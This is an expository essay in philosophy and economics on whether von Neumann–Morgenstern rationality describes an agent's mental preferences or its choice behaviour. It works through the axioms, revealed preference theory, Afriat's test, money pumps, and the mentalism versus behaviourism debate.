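# Von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality: a property of preferences or of behaviour?

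## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove, and what does it leave undefined?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the founding result of expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of rational choice under uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof in the second edition (1947). If an agent ranks uncertain prospects from better to worse, and the ranking meets four conditions, called axioms, then we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. Economists and philosophers often call an agent whose ranking meets the axioms "VNM-rational".

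The ranking is by preference, a word with two readings. On the mentalist reading, preferences are real attitudes inside the agent that help to cause its choices, though a choice can fail to match them. VNM rationality is then a property of the agent's mind. On the behavioural reading, preferences are just the agent's choices or its dispositions to choose, so VNM rationality is a property of its conduct. Whether the theorem supports either reading depends on what its statement and proof contain.

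### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a finite set, such as receiving $0, $40 or $100. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. A certain $40 is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome.

Two lotteries L and M can be combined into a mixture, written αL + (1−α)M, in which L is played with probability α and M otherwise. Suppose L is a coin flip for $100 or nothing, M is a sure $40, and α is 0.6. The mixture then gives a 30% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $0 and a 40% chance of $40. The theory uses only these final probabilities, so it cannot represent a preference between a one-stage gamble and a two-stage gamble with the same final probabilities.

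The preference relation, written ≿, holds between two lotteries when the agent ranks the first at least as good as the second. Two further relations follow from it. Strict preference, L ≻ M, means that L ≿ M holds and M ≿ L does not. Indifference, L ∼ M, means that both hold. The axioms are these:

- *Completeness.* For any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare every pair of lotteries.
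- *Transitivity.* If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. The ranking never runs in a circle.
- *Continuity.* If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1−β)N. No lottery is so bad that even the slightest chance of it spoils a good one, and none is so good that the slightest chance of it redeems a bad one.
- *Independence.* For any N, and any α above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1−α)N ≿ αM + (1−α)N. If two gambles share a component, that component makes no difference to which of them ranks higher.

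### The theorem and a worked example

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the theorem in its modern form. If ≿ obeys the four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≿ M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique except that au + b, with a positive, serves just as well as u.

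Conversely, any ranking by expected utility obeys all four axioms. It is complete and transitive because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. The expected utility of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their expected utilities, weighted by the mixing probabilities, which gives continuity. It also gives independence, because a component shared by two mixtures adds the same amount to both expected utilities and so cannot change which is larger.

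The proof constructs a utility function u from the agent's preferences. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, with B ≻ W. (If B ∼ W, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u works.) By independence, the agent prefers gambles between B and W that give a higher chance of B. By continuity, each outcome x then has exactly one probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability u(x) and W otherwise. Independence also permits replacing every outcome in a lottery L with its matching gamble. The result is a single gamble between B and W, in which the chance of B is Σ L(x)u(x). Since the agent prefers a higher chance of B, it ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

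In the money example, $100 is B and $0 is W, so u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. Then u($40) = 0.5. A 60% chance of $100 has expected utility 0.6, so the agent prefers it to the $40. We can also use these three utilities to work out comparisons that haven't come up yet. For example, an even gamble between $40 and $100 has expected utility 0.75, so the agent must be indifferent between that gamble and a 75% chance of $100.

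If we multiply every utility by ten and add five, the values become 5, 10 and 15. The 60% chance now has an expected utility of 11, compared with 10 for the $40, so the ranking is unchanged. But $100 had twice the utility of $40 on the old scale and has one and a half times as much on the new one, so "twice as good" has no meaning here. Ratios of utility differences stay the same. The increase in utility from $0 to $40 equals the increase from $40 to $100 on every permitted scale, but this equality reflects only the agent's indifference between the $40 and the coin flip. It does not independently measure pleasure or strength of desire.

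### The same numbers under two descriptions

On the mentalist reading, u($40) = 0.5 describes the agent's attitudes. The agent regards the $40 and the coin flip as equally good, and a 60% chance of $100 as better than either. It might still take the $40 over the 60% chance because it misread the ticket or acted out of habit. Its preferences would still satisfy the axioms, and the error would lie in the step from preference to action.

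Utilities can also be read as describing choice dispositions. Suppose $40 has a utility of 0.5 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. On this reading, an agent offered only $40 or a chance p of $100 would take the $40 when p is below 0.5 and the gamble when p is above it. This implies nothing about the agent's internal workings, so a lookup table with the right entries would have the same utilities. An agent with a settled tendency to take the $40 over a 60% chance of $100 would have a different preference, rather than be failing to act on this one.

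The proof is the same in both cases, because it uses only the facts about which pairs of lotteries stand in the relation ≿. This is easy to see in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which sets out the theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks each inference mechanically. Li's code represents preference as a two-place relation on lotteries, named "pref", and assumes nothing about it beyond the axioms.

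The continuity axiom in Li's code is flawed. It assumes strict preference only between the best and worst of three lotteries, so the middle one can be the same as the best. The axiom then requires some mixture of the best and worst lotteries to be strictly preferred to the best, which independence rules out. Only an agent indifferent among all lotteries could satisfy Li's axioms as printed. The usual wording, with strict preference at both steps, avoids this problem, and "pref" is a bare relation in both versions.

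The relation ≿ need not involve an agent. For example, we can rank lotteries whose prizes are the books in a library by expected number of pages. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence. Its "utility function" is the page count, yet nobody in the example wants or chooses anything. To apply the theorem to a person or a machine, we have to add that ≿ is that agent's preference and say what a preference is.

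### What the founders took preference to be

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that every claim to measure a quantity must ultimately rest on "some immediate sensation", which possibly cannot and certainly need not be analysed further. For utility, they named "the immediate sensation of preference" of one object over another. The vocabulary is mentalist, but they used it to answer a question about measurement, and they compared the case with measurement in the physical sciences. They also held that the notions of utility and preference begin as mere definitions and come under "empirical control" only through the theories built on them. These passages give little support for reading them as behaviourists, and only slightly more for crediting them with a worked-out theory of mind. *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (1989), a close study of the passages, was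 written partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that economists of the ordinalist school had argued for giving up numerical utility altogether, which would leave no average to maximise. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way to recover the numbers from choices under uncertainty, and von Neumann later rediscovered it. Choices among sure sums reveal only an order, such as that an agent prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to $0. To set the utility of $40 at 0.5, we also need to know how the agent compares $40 with a gamble between the other two sums.

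Ramsey changed his view of what such numbers describe within three years, at least for probability. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability in his earlier essay "Truth and Probability" and took subjective probability instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On the later view, degrees of belief get their meaning from a theory of action, which seems far from immediate sensations. The note is about belief, though, so a reader would have to extend its argument to reach the same conclusion about preference.

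Of the founders, the statistician Leonard Savage tied preference to decisions most explicitly. His theorem starts from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and it yields probabilities as well as utilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that, "loosely speaking", the act a person prefers is the one they would decide on if only those two acts were available. He thought it very important to determine preferences "by decisions between acts and not by response to introspective questions".

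Savage also saw that indifference is a problem for this test. An agent indifferent between $40 and the coin flip still has to take one of them, so the choice doesn't reveal a preference. He proposed adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either option and seeing whether the choice follows the bonus. He conceded that this begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what the person would count as a small bonus.

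Savage relied on introspection after all when he defended his first axiom, which combines completeness and transitivity. He did not see how to refute someone who claimed to be rational but rejected the axioms as contrary to his taste. He could only report that when he found a cycle among three of his own preferences, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and that on reflection at least one of the three was no longer a preference. This is hard to reconcile with the official test. If a preference is what a person would decide, a feeling cannot show that one of his preferences was merely alleged; he would have to decide differently. Perhaps that is what Savage meant, since he added that reversing one of the three was never hard.

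Savage also drew a separate distinction between two uses of the axioms. They can be used to predict how people or animals behave, or as a standard of consistency, like logic, by which a person checks his own decisions. Savage cared mainly about the second use. For that purpose, he thought it just right to ask people what they would do, rather than asking how they feel or having them make real choices.

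### Choices, dispositions and policies

"Behaviour" is itself loose, and at least three different things go by the name.

In its narrowest sense, behaviour is the record of which options an agent chose, when, and from what set. Such a record is always finite and usually incomplete. Savage gives the example of a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. If he is offered all three, he takes the swim, and nobody can then find out how he ranks the other two. Offering him the shower or the beer afterwards doesn't help, because he would then be choosing between a swim plus a shower and a swim plus a beer. Savage reports a remedy from W. Allen Wallis, in which the man ranks all three in advance, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. His ranking gives all three pairwise comparisons.

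A choice disposition is what the agent would choose from a given set of options, whether or not it ever faces them. The axioms apply to every pair of lotteries, and there are infinitely many pairs, so no record of actual choices could supply the complete preference relation the theorem requires. The behavioural reading therefore needs dispositions. Economists have a separate literature on what a finite record can test.

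A policy is larger still. Levine defines it as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. Savage had the same idea and illustrated it with a man about to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. The man chooses among plans, such as breaking it in and, "in case of disaster", having toast. Savage treated the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. He admitted that planning an entire life this way is "utterly ridiculous", and recommended it for problems small enough to survey.

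A disposition and a policy can differ when choices depend on the past. For example, someone who chooses coffee over tea at breakfast and tea over coffee at four o'clock has no steady disposition towards the two drinks, but may be following one simple rule all day.

### Money pumps and coherence arguments

The theorem doesn't give an agent a reason to obey the axioms. The best-known attempt to give one is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

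Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the same example with pizza toppings, except that the agent pays a penny for one swap and the others are free. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the original slice and the penny would have been strictly better.

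This is a coherence argument, and its standing differs from that of the theorem. The theorem is mathematics. It links axioms to a representation, and it contains no traders, no fees and no claim that loss is bad. The pump links a violation of one axiom to a loss, and it needs premises about the agent and its surroundings:

- The agent trades whenever it prefers what is on offer.
- A cent is too little to overturn any of the three preferences.
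- At each step the agent consults only its preference between the two items in front of it, and ignores both the trades behind it and those to come.
- By the agent's own lights, A with three cents fewer is worse than A.

Under the mentalist reading, trading on one's preferences is a real assumption, since an agent could have cyclic attitudes and never act on them. Under the behavioural reading, it is close to true by definition, because preferring C to A means being disposed to take C when A is the alternative. But this definition does not establish the third premise, because a disposition towards a pair of items on their own does not settle what the agent does midway through a sequence. An agent with cyclic dispositions could have a policy of refusing any trade back to something it had already given up, in which case it would stop at B after losing two cents.

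Even where such an argument succeeds, its conclusion may be modest. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If no other allocation of the money would save more, his behaviour fits some consistent price per life, setting aside options too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky adds that this does not prove that Robert has a dollar figure in mind. Robert might accept every option below $500,000 a life, reject every option above $600,000, and have no options in between. His behaviour would then fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, even if he had never thought of either.

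People draw two conclusions from arguments of this kind. The first is that an agent *should* obey the axioms to avoid foreseeable waste, and the second is that it *will* obey them. Levine supports the second by arguing that agents with exploitable inconsistencies lose out, so competition "may therefore select" for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Writers on advanced AI rely on the second conclusion, which requires everything the first does, plus traders or rivals who would actually exploit the inconsistencies.

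## Can preferences be reduced to choices?

The attempt to define preference by choice, known as revealed preference theory, began in the theory of consumer demand. By the 1930s economists had largely given up measurable utility in favour of bare rankings of goods, but nobody could observe the ranking in a shopper's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to do without such rankings, "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis", by deriving the theory's claims about demand from conditions on purchases alone.

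The name now covers more than that. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, applies it to a research programme that builds utility functions from choice data, to the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and to the thesis that preferences are just patterns in choice. Only the last thesis is the behavioural reading. A mentalist can use every theorem in the research programme and treat choices as evidence of mental states. The case for the behavioural reading still starts with those theorems, because they show how much of a preference relation can be derived from choices.

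### From choices to a ranking

Samuelson's condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent buys bundle x when it could have afforded a different bundle y, it never buys y when it can afford x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to cover chains of purchases. Beck recounts that the strengthened version has the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory.

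Kenneth Arrow dropped prices and budgets in 1959 and considered choices from menus of any kind. A choice function picks out, from each menu, the options the agent would be willing to take. Amartya Sen (1971) split the requirement on such a function into two conditions:

- *Contraction.* An option acceptable from a menu stays acceptable from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- *Expansion.* If two options are both acceptable from a menu, then from any larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is.

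A choice function that covers every finite menu meets both conditions exactly when some complete and transitive ranking places the acceptable options in each menu above the rest. The choices determine this ranking, because x ranks at least as high as y if x is acceptable when only x and y are on offer. At least one option in every pair is acceptable, so the ranking is complete.

For transitivity, suppose x ranks at least as high as y, y ranks at least as high as z, and the agent can choose from all three. If z is acceptable from all three, then by contraction it is also acceptable from the pair y and z. Since y is acceptable from that pair too, expansion makes y acceptable from all three. By the same reasoning, if y is acceptable from all three, so is x. At least one of the three must be acceptable, so x is. By contraction, x is then acceptable from the pair x and z, so it ranks at least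 as high as z.

The reduction is most convincing here, because the ranking contains exactly the information in the choice function. Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, but they concede that in this ideal case one might regard the question of what preferences are over and above choices as mainly metaphysical. However, the function has to cover every pair and every triple of options, so it describes dispositions to choose, and no record of actual choices could contain it. It also returns every acceptable option, whereas a person making a choice takes only one, so Savage's difficulty with indifference arises again.

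### What a finite record can show

Sydney Afriat's theorem (1967) applies to the data an economist might really have, which is a finite list of purchases and the prices at which the agent made them. Suppose there are two goods, and the agent makes these two purchases:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

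When the agent bought (1, 2), it could have bought (2, 1) instead and spent the money left over on more of either good. If it always prefers more of a good to less, it must therefore strictly prefer (1, 2) to (2, 1). The other purchase implies the reverse, so no utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both choices. Without that restriction, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases.

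Afriat's theorem generalises this. The chosen bundle in each purchase counts as ranked at least as high as every bundle that cost no more, and strictly higher than every bundle that cost less. If and only if these comparisons never form a cycle containing a strict one, there is a utility function, increasing in each good, under which every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

Afriat also proposed an index of how far a record falls short of consistency. We treat a purchased bundle as at least as good as another only if the other cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and look for the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example, a bundle bought for 5 counts as strictly preferred to one costing 4 whenever e is above 0.8. At 0.8, the adjusted spending is also 4, which is compatible with indifference, so the efficiency index is 0.8. A fully consistent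 record scores 1. Researchers have run the same test on language models.

If the two purchases are exchanged, so that the agent buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), the contradiction disappears, because each bundle costs 4 and the other would have cost 5. Afriat's construction then yields a utility function that fits this record, the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities. The product x₁x₂ fits the record equally well, but the two functions imply different choices in new cases. At prices (1, 3), with 6 to spend, an agent with the first function buys (6, 0), while an agent with the product function buys (3, 1). Economists who fit a utility function to past choices to predict new ones therefore have to assume something about its shape. On the behavioural reading, the two functions differ about what the agent would do at the new prices, which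 the two purchases don't determine.

An agent can also pass Afriat's test without being VNM-rational, because the test involves no probabilities. Suppose the first good is dollars paid if a fair coin lands heads, and the second is dollars paid if it lands tails. An agent that always spends nine-tenths of its budget on the first good passes the test. With 10 to spend at prices (2, 1), it buys (4.5, 1). The bundle (1, 4.5) is the same lottery and costs only 6.5, so no expected utility maximiser who wants more money would make this purchase. Economists have devised further tests for expected utility.

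### Reasons for stopping at choice

The theorems do not require anyone to identify preference with choice. Samuelson did so because utility could not be measured. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices can test an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

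Dietrich and List reply that the evidence available to a science grows, and that economists are free to use verbal reports or physiological measurements. They add that a theory's content can go beyond its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. Herbert Simon's satisficer, who settles for an option that is good enough, shows that choice can be explained without maximisation. These are good replies to a rule about evidence, but they don't settle what preferences are. A verbal report might be evidence of an inner attitude or only of what the speaker would choose.

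Ken Binmore defends the reduction in *Rational Decisions* (2008). He argues that economists assign A more utility than B because a person chooses A over B, so it is a fallacy to say that the person chooses A because it has more utility for them. On this view, utility is a way of describing consistent behaviour and does not measure anything inside the agent.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, offers a more practical reason to treat preferences as choices, one that doesn't depend on scepticism about mental states. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. If preferences are choices, a theorist can analyse any consistent chooser without knowing what goes on inside it, which Thoma calls black-boxing.

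Beck answers that a mentalist can have the same advantage by being a functionalist. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, whatever it is made of. They can therefore ascribe the same preference to a pigeon and a person without knowing the mechanism in either. This seems right, and it removes black-boxing as a reason to choose between the two readings, though it doesn't give a reason to prefer the mentalist one.

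### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman have used cases of mistaken belief to argue that preferences cannot be choices, since the same preference leads to different choices when beliefs change. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi to going without would predict his later choices badly. Nobody can infer Sam's preference from what he ate without knowing what he believed he was eating.

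The objection applies directly to the axioms. Suppose the earlier agent, indifferent between $40 and a coin flip for $100, takes $40 over a 60% chance of $100 because it misreads the 60 as 30. This choice violates the axioms if we describe the options as they were printed, because it conflicts with the rest of the agent's ranking. But if we describe them as the agent understood them, it did what an expected utility maximiser with its preferences would do. So we need to know what the agent believed before we can say whether its choices are VNM-rational.

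Thoma, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), accepts this but argues that it does little to undermine the theory. She argues that revealed preference theorists must adopt a limited mentalism about options, describing them in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but can still treat preference as choice among the options so described. Beck reports that Thoma places two conditions on these descriptions. They must be consistent with what the agent believes about its actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are themselves consistent, and they must include any feature whose believed presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. On this account, Sam prefers what he believed was avocado, because that is what he chose.

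This means giving up the thesis about evidence, since someone now has to find out what Sam believed. In a passage that Beck quotes, Guala complains that a behaviourist who does this is using the psychological concepts "she intended to eliminate in the first place". That complaint is fair against Samuelson, and against Gul and Pesendorfer. It has less force against Thoma, who aims to avoid claims about what motivates people but never promised to avoid beliefs.

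Beck therefore argues instead that a feature that would change the agent's choice is simply a feature that the agent's preferences track. If so, Thoma's second condition reintroduces motives under another name. But a behaviourist will reply that "tracking" a feature just means that the agent would choose differently depending on whether the feature was present. Beck has shown that the two sides need the same information, but not that this information is about motives.

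A more serious difficulty is that we usually rely on people's preferences to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. We conclude that Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado partly because we assume he would not want to eat wasabi by the spoonful. If we need to know someone's beliefs to describe their preferences, and their preferences to discover their beliefs, then their choices alone may not determine either. Savage's theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences among acts, but different combinations of the two can fit the same choices.

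In game theory, Hausman found another problem with reducing preferences to choices. A player needs utilities for outcomes that only the other player can bring about, so she never gets to choose between them. A behaviourist can appeal to what she would choose if she could. This works for sums of money, but not for every outcome. I cannot choose the outcome "my partner freely decided to trust me", because if I select it, my partner hasn't freely decided. A person can plainly want to be trusted, even though there is no choice that this preference could consist in.

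### Can a preference explain a choice?

If my preference for a vegetarian dish is nothing more than my choosing it, then I can't have chosen it because I preferred it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, separates two objections. One is that explaining choices by preferences is then circular. The other is that scientific theories should give causal explanations where they can, and revealed preference theory gives none. She answers that both objections assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favour of a unificationist one, on which we explain something by showing that it belongs to a general pattern that also covers much else. A preference for vegetarian food then explains today's lunch by showing that it fits a pattern that includes many other meals.

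This answers the charge of circularity. Treating preferences as dispositions answers it too, since a disposition covers more than the choice it is invoked to explain. It is less clear whether the dispositional view can account for preferences causing choices. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, thought that behaviourism might turn out to be the only defensible interpretation of rational choice theory that avoids unobservable entities. In his view, though, that interpretation denies preferences a causal role and cuts the economic theory of choice off from psychology.

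Some behaviourists have tried to show that preferences can be choices and still cause choices, using the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. Beck tests this on the independence axiom. An agent who prefers coffee to tea must also prefer a coin flip for coffee to the same coin flip for tea. If preferences are choices and the choice between the drinks causes the choice between the gambles, then changing only the first should change the second. But if someone jogs her elbow so that she picks up the tea, her choice between the gambles will not change, because whatever made her want coffee has not changed. Both choices have a common cause, and Beck concludes that this cause is what economists mean by preference.

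The argument succeeds against anyone who identifies preferences with particular acts. But a jogged elbow can change what someone does without changing their dispositions, so someone who identifies preferences with dispositions can accept the whole argument. Beck anticipates a similar response and replies that if changing the preference also means changing whatever produces the choices, it is hard to see how the behaviourist differs from a functionalist. At that point the two sides nearly agree about the facts.

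Christopher Clarke, another recent defender, holds that "preference" is a technical term in economics. If so, its definition need not fit the everyday idea that wants cause actions. Thoma uses this difference between economics and everyday talk to argue against mentalism. Suppose an agent drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a consistent ranking, the theorist has to rank options as detailed as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on an ordinary day". In everyday life, we would explain her choices only by coarser desires, for coffee or for calm. People can choose sensibly without having formed attitudes to the detailed options, so Thoma thinks a mentalist who ascribes such attitudes to them is usually wrong.

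Beck replies that functionalists can take their roles from economic theory rather than everyday psychology. They can then count the whole mechanism that responds to taste and to meetings as the preference, even though the agent is aware of only parts of it. He adds that mentalists, unlike behaviourists, are committed to a claim about the mechanism behind the choices. If we had watched this agent only on ordinary days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice we saw. As a description of her mechanism, it would be false, because a meeting would have changed her choice.

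The example distinguishes what she did from what she would do, but not behaviour from mind, since a behaviourist who ascribed to her a disposition always to choose coffee would be just as wrong. Beck's functionalism also puts few constraints on the mechanism. By his account, ascribing preferences and beliefs rules out mechanisms that could produce only some of the choices those preferences and beliefs imply, but not a lookup table that could produce all of them. Those who want preferences to be attitudes in a richer sense will need a stricter condition.

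### Commitment and the polite guest

Sen raised another objection to identifying preference with choice in "Rational Fools" (1977). A person acts from commitment, in Sen's sense, when he chooses an option that he expects to leave him worse off than another available option, perhaps because he thinks he owes it to someone. If preference is choice, he prefers the option he chose. An economist who also treats preference as a measure of welfare will then wrongly conclude that the person is better off with that option.

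The case shows that a choice may not promote the chooser's welfare, but a behaviourist can accept this and stop using preference as a measure of welfare. Hausman, a mentalist, also separates preference from welfare. He takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations, which rank options by everything the agent considers relevant, including duty. Beck points out that, on this view, people can choose against their preferences only if they have a false belief. Hausman therefore ties preference to choice more closely than mentalism requires, since other mentalists would allow a person to act against a preference out of habit.

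In a later example from Sen, a dinner guest who takes the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. If the large apple had already gone, he would have taken the small one. This violates the contraction condition, because he chooses the medium apple from all three but rejects it when only the medium and small ones are left. No ranking of the three apples fits his choices, yet he isn't being irrational.

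A theorist can make the guest's choices consistent by redescribing the outcomes, so that taking the medium apple when it is the largest left counts as a different outcome from taking it when a larger one remains. Dietrich and List think the important question is why he chose as he did. He might be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. All of these explanations fit his choices, but Dietrich and List think there can still be a fact about which is correct, and that we might discover it by asking him.

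We might also discover the guest's motive by offering him more choices. If the host leaves the room, a guest who only wants approval will take the large apple, while one who cares about the rule will not. To that extent, the example shows that two menus are too few to distinguish the motives. The mentalist conclusion requires two explanations that agree about everything the guest would ever choose and still differ. Dietrich and List believe this is possible because the explanations would attribute different mechanisms and experiences to him, and he would give different reports if he answered truthfully. Gul and Pesendorfer would call the two explanations one theory. The remaining disagreement is about whether an inner difference that never affects a choice could be a difference in preference, rather than about the evidence.

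### Are preferences like electrons?

Dietrich and List argue on general grounds that the inner difference is real. In any normal science, they say, we should provisionally accept the entities that our best theories are committed to, whether or not we can observe them. Few people doubt that electrons exist, though physicists see only the trails they leave in a cloud chamber. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. So, unless we have independent reason to doubt the theories, we should accept that these relations and functions correspond to something real. Dietrich and List add that playing such a role is at least a sign of being a mental state, because preferences motivate an agent's actions.

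The weak point is the word "role", which can mean a formal role or a causal one. In the formal theory, the preference relation is a ranking from which the theorist derives choices. If someone always chose the longer book, a ranking by page count could play that role. Motivating an action is a causal role, and the mathematics doesn't show that preferences have it. A behaviourist can accept that the relation corresponds to something real, a stable pattern of dispositions, but deny that it is a separate thing that causes them.

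The comparison with physics has a similar limit. Physicists measure the electron's charge and mass in several independent ways, and the results agree. The VNM construction derives utilities from the preference relation alone, so if choices are our only evidence of that relation, the utilities give us no independent check on it. The analogy becomes stronger the more that other evidence, such as reports, response times or brain measurements, predicts the same ranking. Whether it does is an empirical question that economists cannot settle by examining what their theories assume.

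Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both readings because he thinks neither fits scientific practice. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causal bases. In an example that Beck takes from him, neither Tony nor Vince contributes to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give anything, and he regrets this. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give whatever the others did. The two men behave the same way, but Tony's behaviour would change if his expectations did.

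This explains, as Guala notes, why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. They can rely on the disposition without knowing what underlies it. This view also fits most of the arguments above. A disposition stays the same when a jogged elbow changes the choice, it can differ between people who have made the same choices, and it leads to a choice only together with a belief. Beck thinks that Tony's regret still favours the mentalist, because we can use it to guess that he would respond to his neighbours before we have seen him do so. The regret is certainly evidence, and on Guala's view too it could be evidence about the basis of Tony's disposition. Whether to call a belief-dependent disposition with an inner basis "behavioural" or "mental" seems largely a choice of words. The remaining substantive disagreement is over how much structure that basis must have, which the axioms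 don't specify.

### Description and advice

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that how we should interpret decision theory depends on what we want the theory for. He prefers the mentalistic interpretation for describing how people decide, but holds that a normative theory, which tells people how they should decide, needs the behaviouristic one.

Okasha contrasts the view that credences (degrees of belief) and utilities are psychologically real with the view that they merely represent an agent's preferences. A person could accept the second view and still hold that preferences are mental attitudes. So even if Okasha is right, it doesn't follow that normative theorists must identify preferences with choices.

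The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem itself provides an argument for his view of utilities. Suppose an agent has a real strength of desire for each sum of money, measuring 0 for nothing, 0.4 for $40 and 1 for $100. The agent is cautious, and is indifferent between $40 and a coin flip for $100. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms, with a VNM utility of 0.5 for the $40. But it isn't maximising its expected strength of desire, which is 0.5 for the coin flip and only 0.4 for the $40, and nothing in the theorem implies that it should. Advising people to maximise the expectation of a psychologically real quantity therefore requires some other argument, whereas advising them to maximise VNM utility only means advising them to obey the axioms.

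The argument does not carry over to preferences. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the objection that if choice reveals preference with no gap between them, decision theory has too little normative force, because it cannot restrict what an agent does in a new situation. If preferences are past choices, an agent offered something wholly unfamiliar has no preference to act on. If they are dispositions to choose, the agent has a preference but cannot fail to act on it, because whatever it is disposed to choose is what it prefers.

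The behavioural reading still allows one kind of irrationality, which is inconsistency among an agent's dispositions to choose. Suppose the agent who is indifferent between $40 and the coin flip reads the ticket correctly and is still disposed to take $40 over a 60% chance of $100. If it also prefers a higher chance of the $100 to a lower one, its dispositions cannot all fit the axioms. It could restore consistency by taking the 60% chance, or by demanding better odds than a coin flip before giving up $40. The axioms do not favour either repair. On the mentalist reading, the agent's preferences may determine which repair is right. If it regards the 60% chance as better, then taking the $40 was the mistake, and its other choices can stand.

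A behaviourist can still advise people to check their dispositions for conflicts, as Savage did. But Savage resolved his own cycle by reflection, and someone who thinks that such reflection can get the answer wrong has to hold that something other than the choices determines the right answer, since the choices themselves conflict.

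## Does acting like an expected utility maximiser show what the agent believes and wants?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, a proof that a relation obeys certain axioms if and only if some utility function represents it. It shows that a VNM-rational agent is at least an as-if maximiser, meaning its choices match those of an expected utility maximiser, whatever process produces them. Many economists and philosophers also treat the utilities as the strengths of the agent's desires and, in Savage's version, the probabilities as its degrees of belief. That interpretation needs premises that the theorems don't supply.

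### Is utility a measure of desire?

Take the agent who is indifferent between $40 and a coin flip for $100, so that its utilities for $0, $40 and $100 are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose its desires for these sums really have strengths 0, 0.25 and 1, and it evaluates a lottery by taking the square root of each strength, averaging the roots by probability, and squaring the result. It then scores the $40 at 0.25 and a 60% chance of $100 at 0.36, while an expected utility maximiser with the utilities above would score them at 0.5 and 0.6. The agent's score for any lottery is the square of the lottery's expected utility, and squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the two procedures rank all lotteries the same way.

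If U(L) = Σ L(x)u(x) represents the agent's ranking of lotteries, then so does f(U(L)) for any strictly increasing function f. The theorem makes u unique up to au + b only among functions whose expected value represents the ranking. The agent's strengths of desire could be u, u² or any other increasing function of u. Its preferences show that it wants $100 more than $40, but the theorem alone doesn't show by how much.

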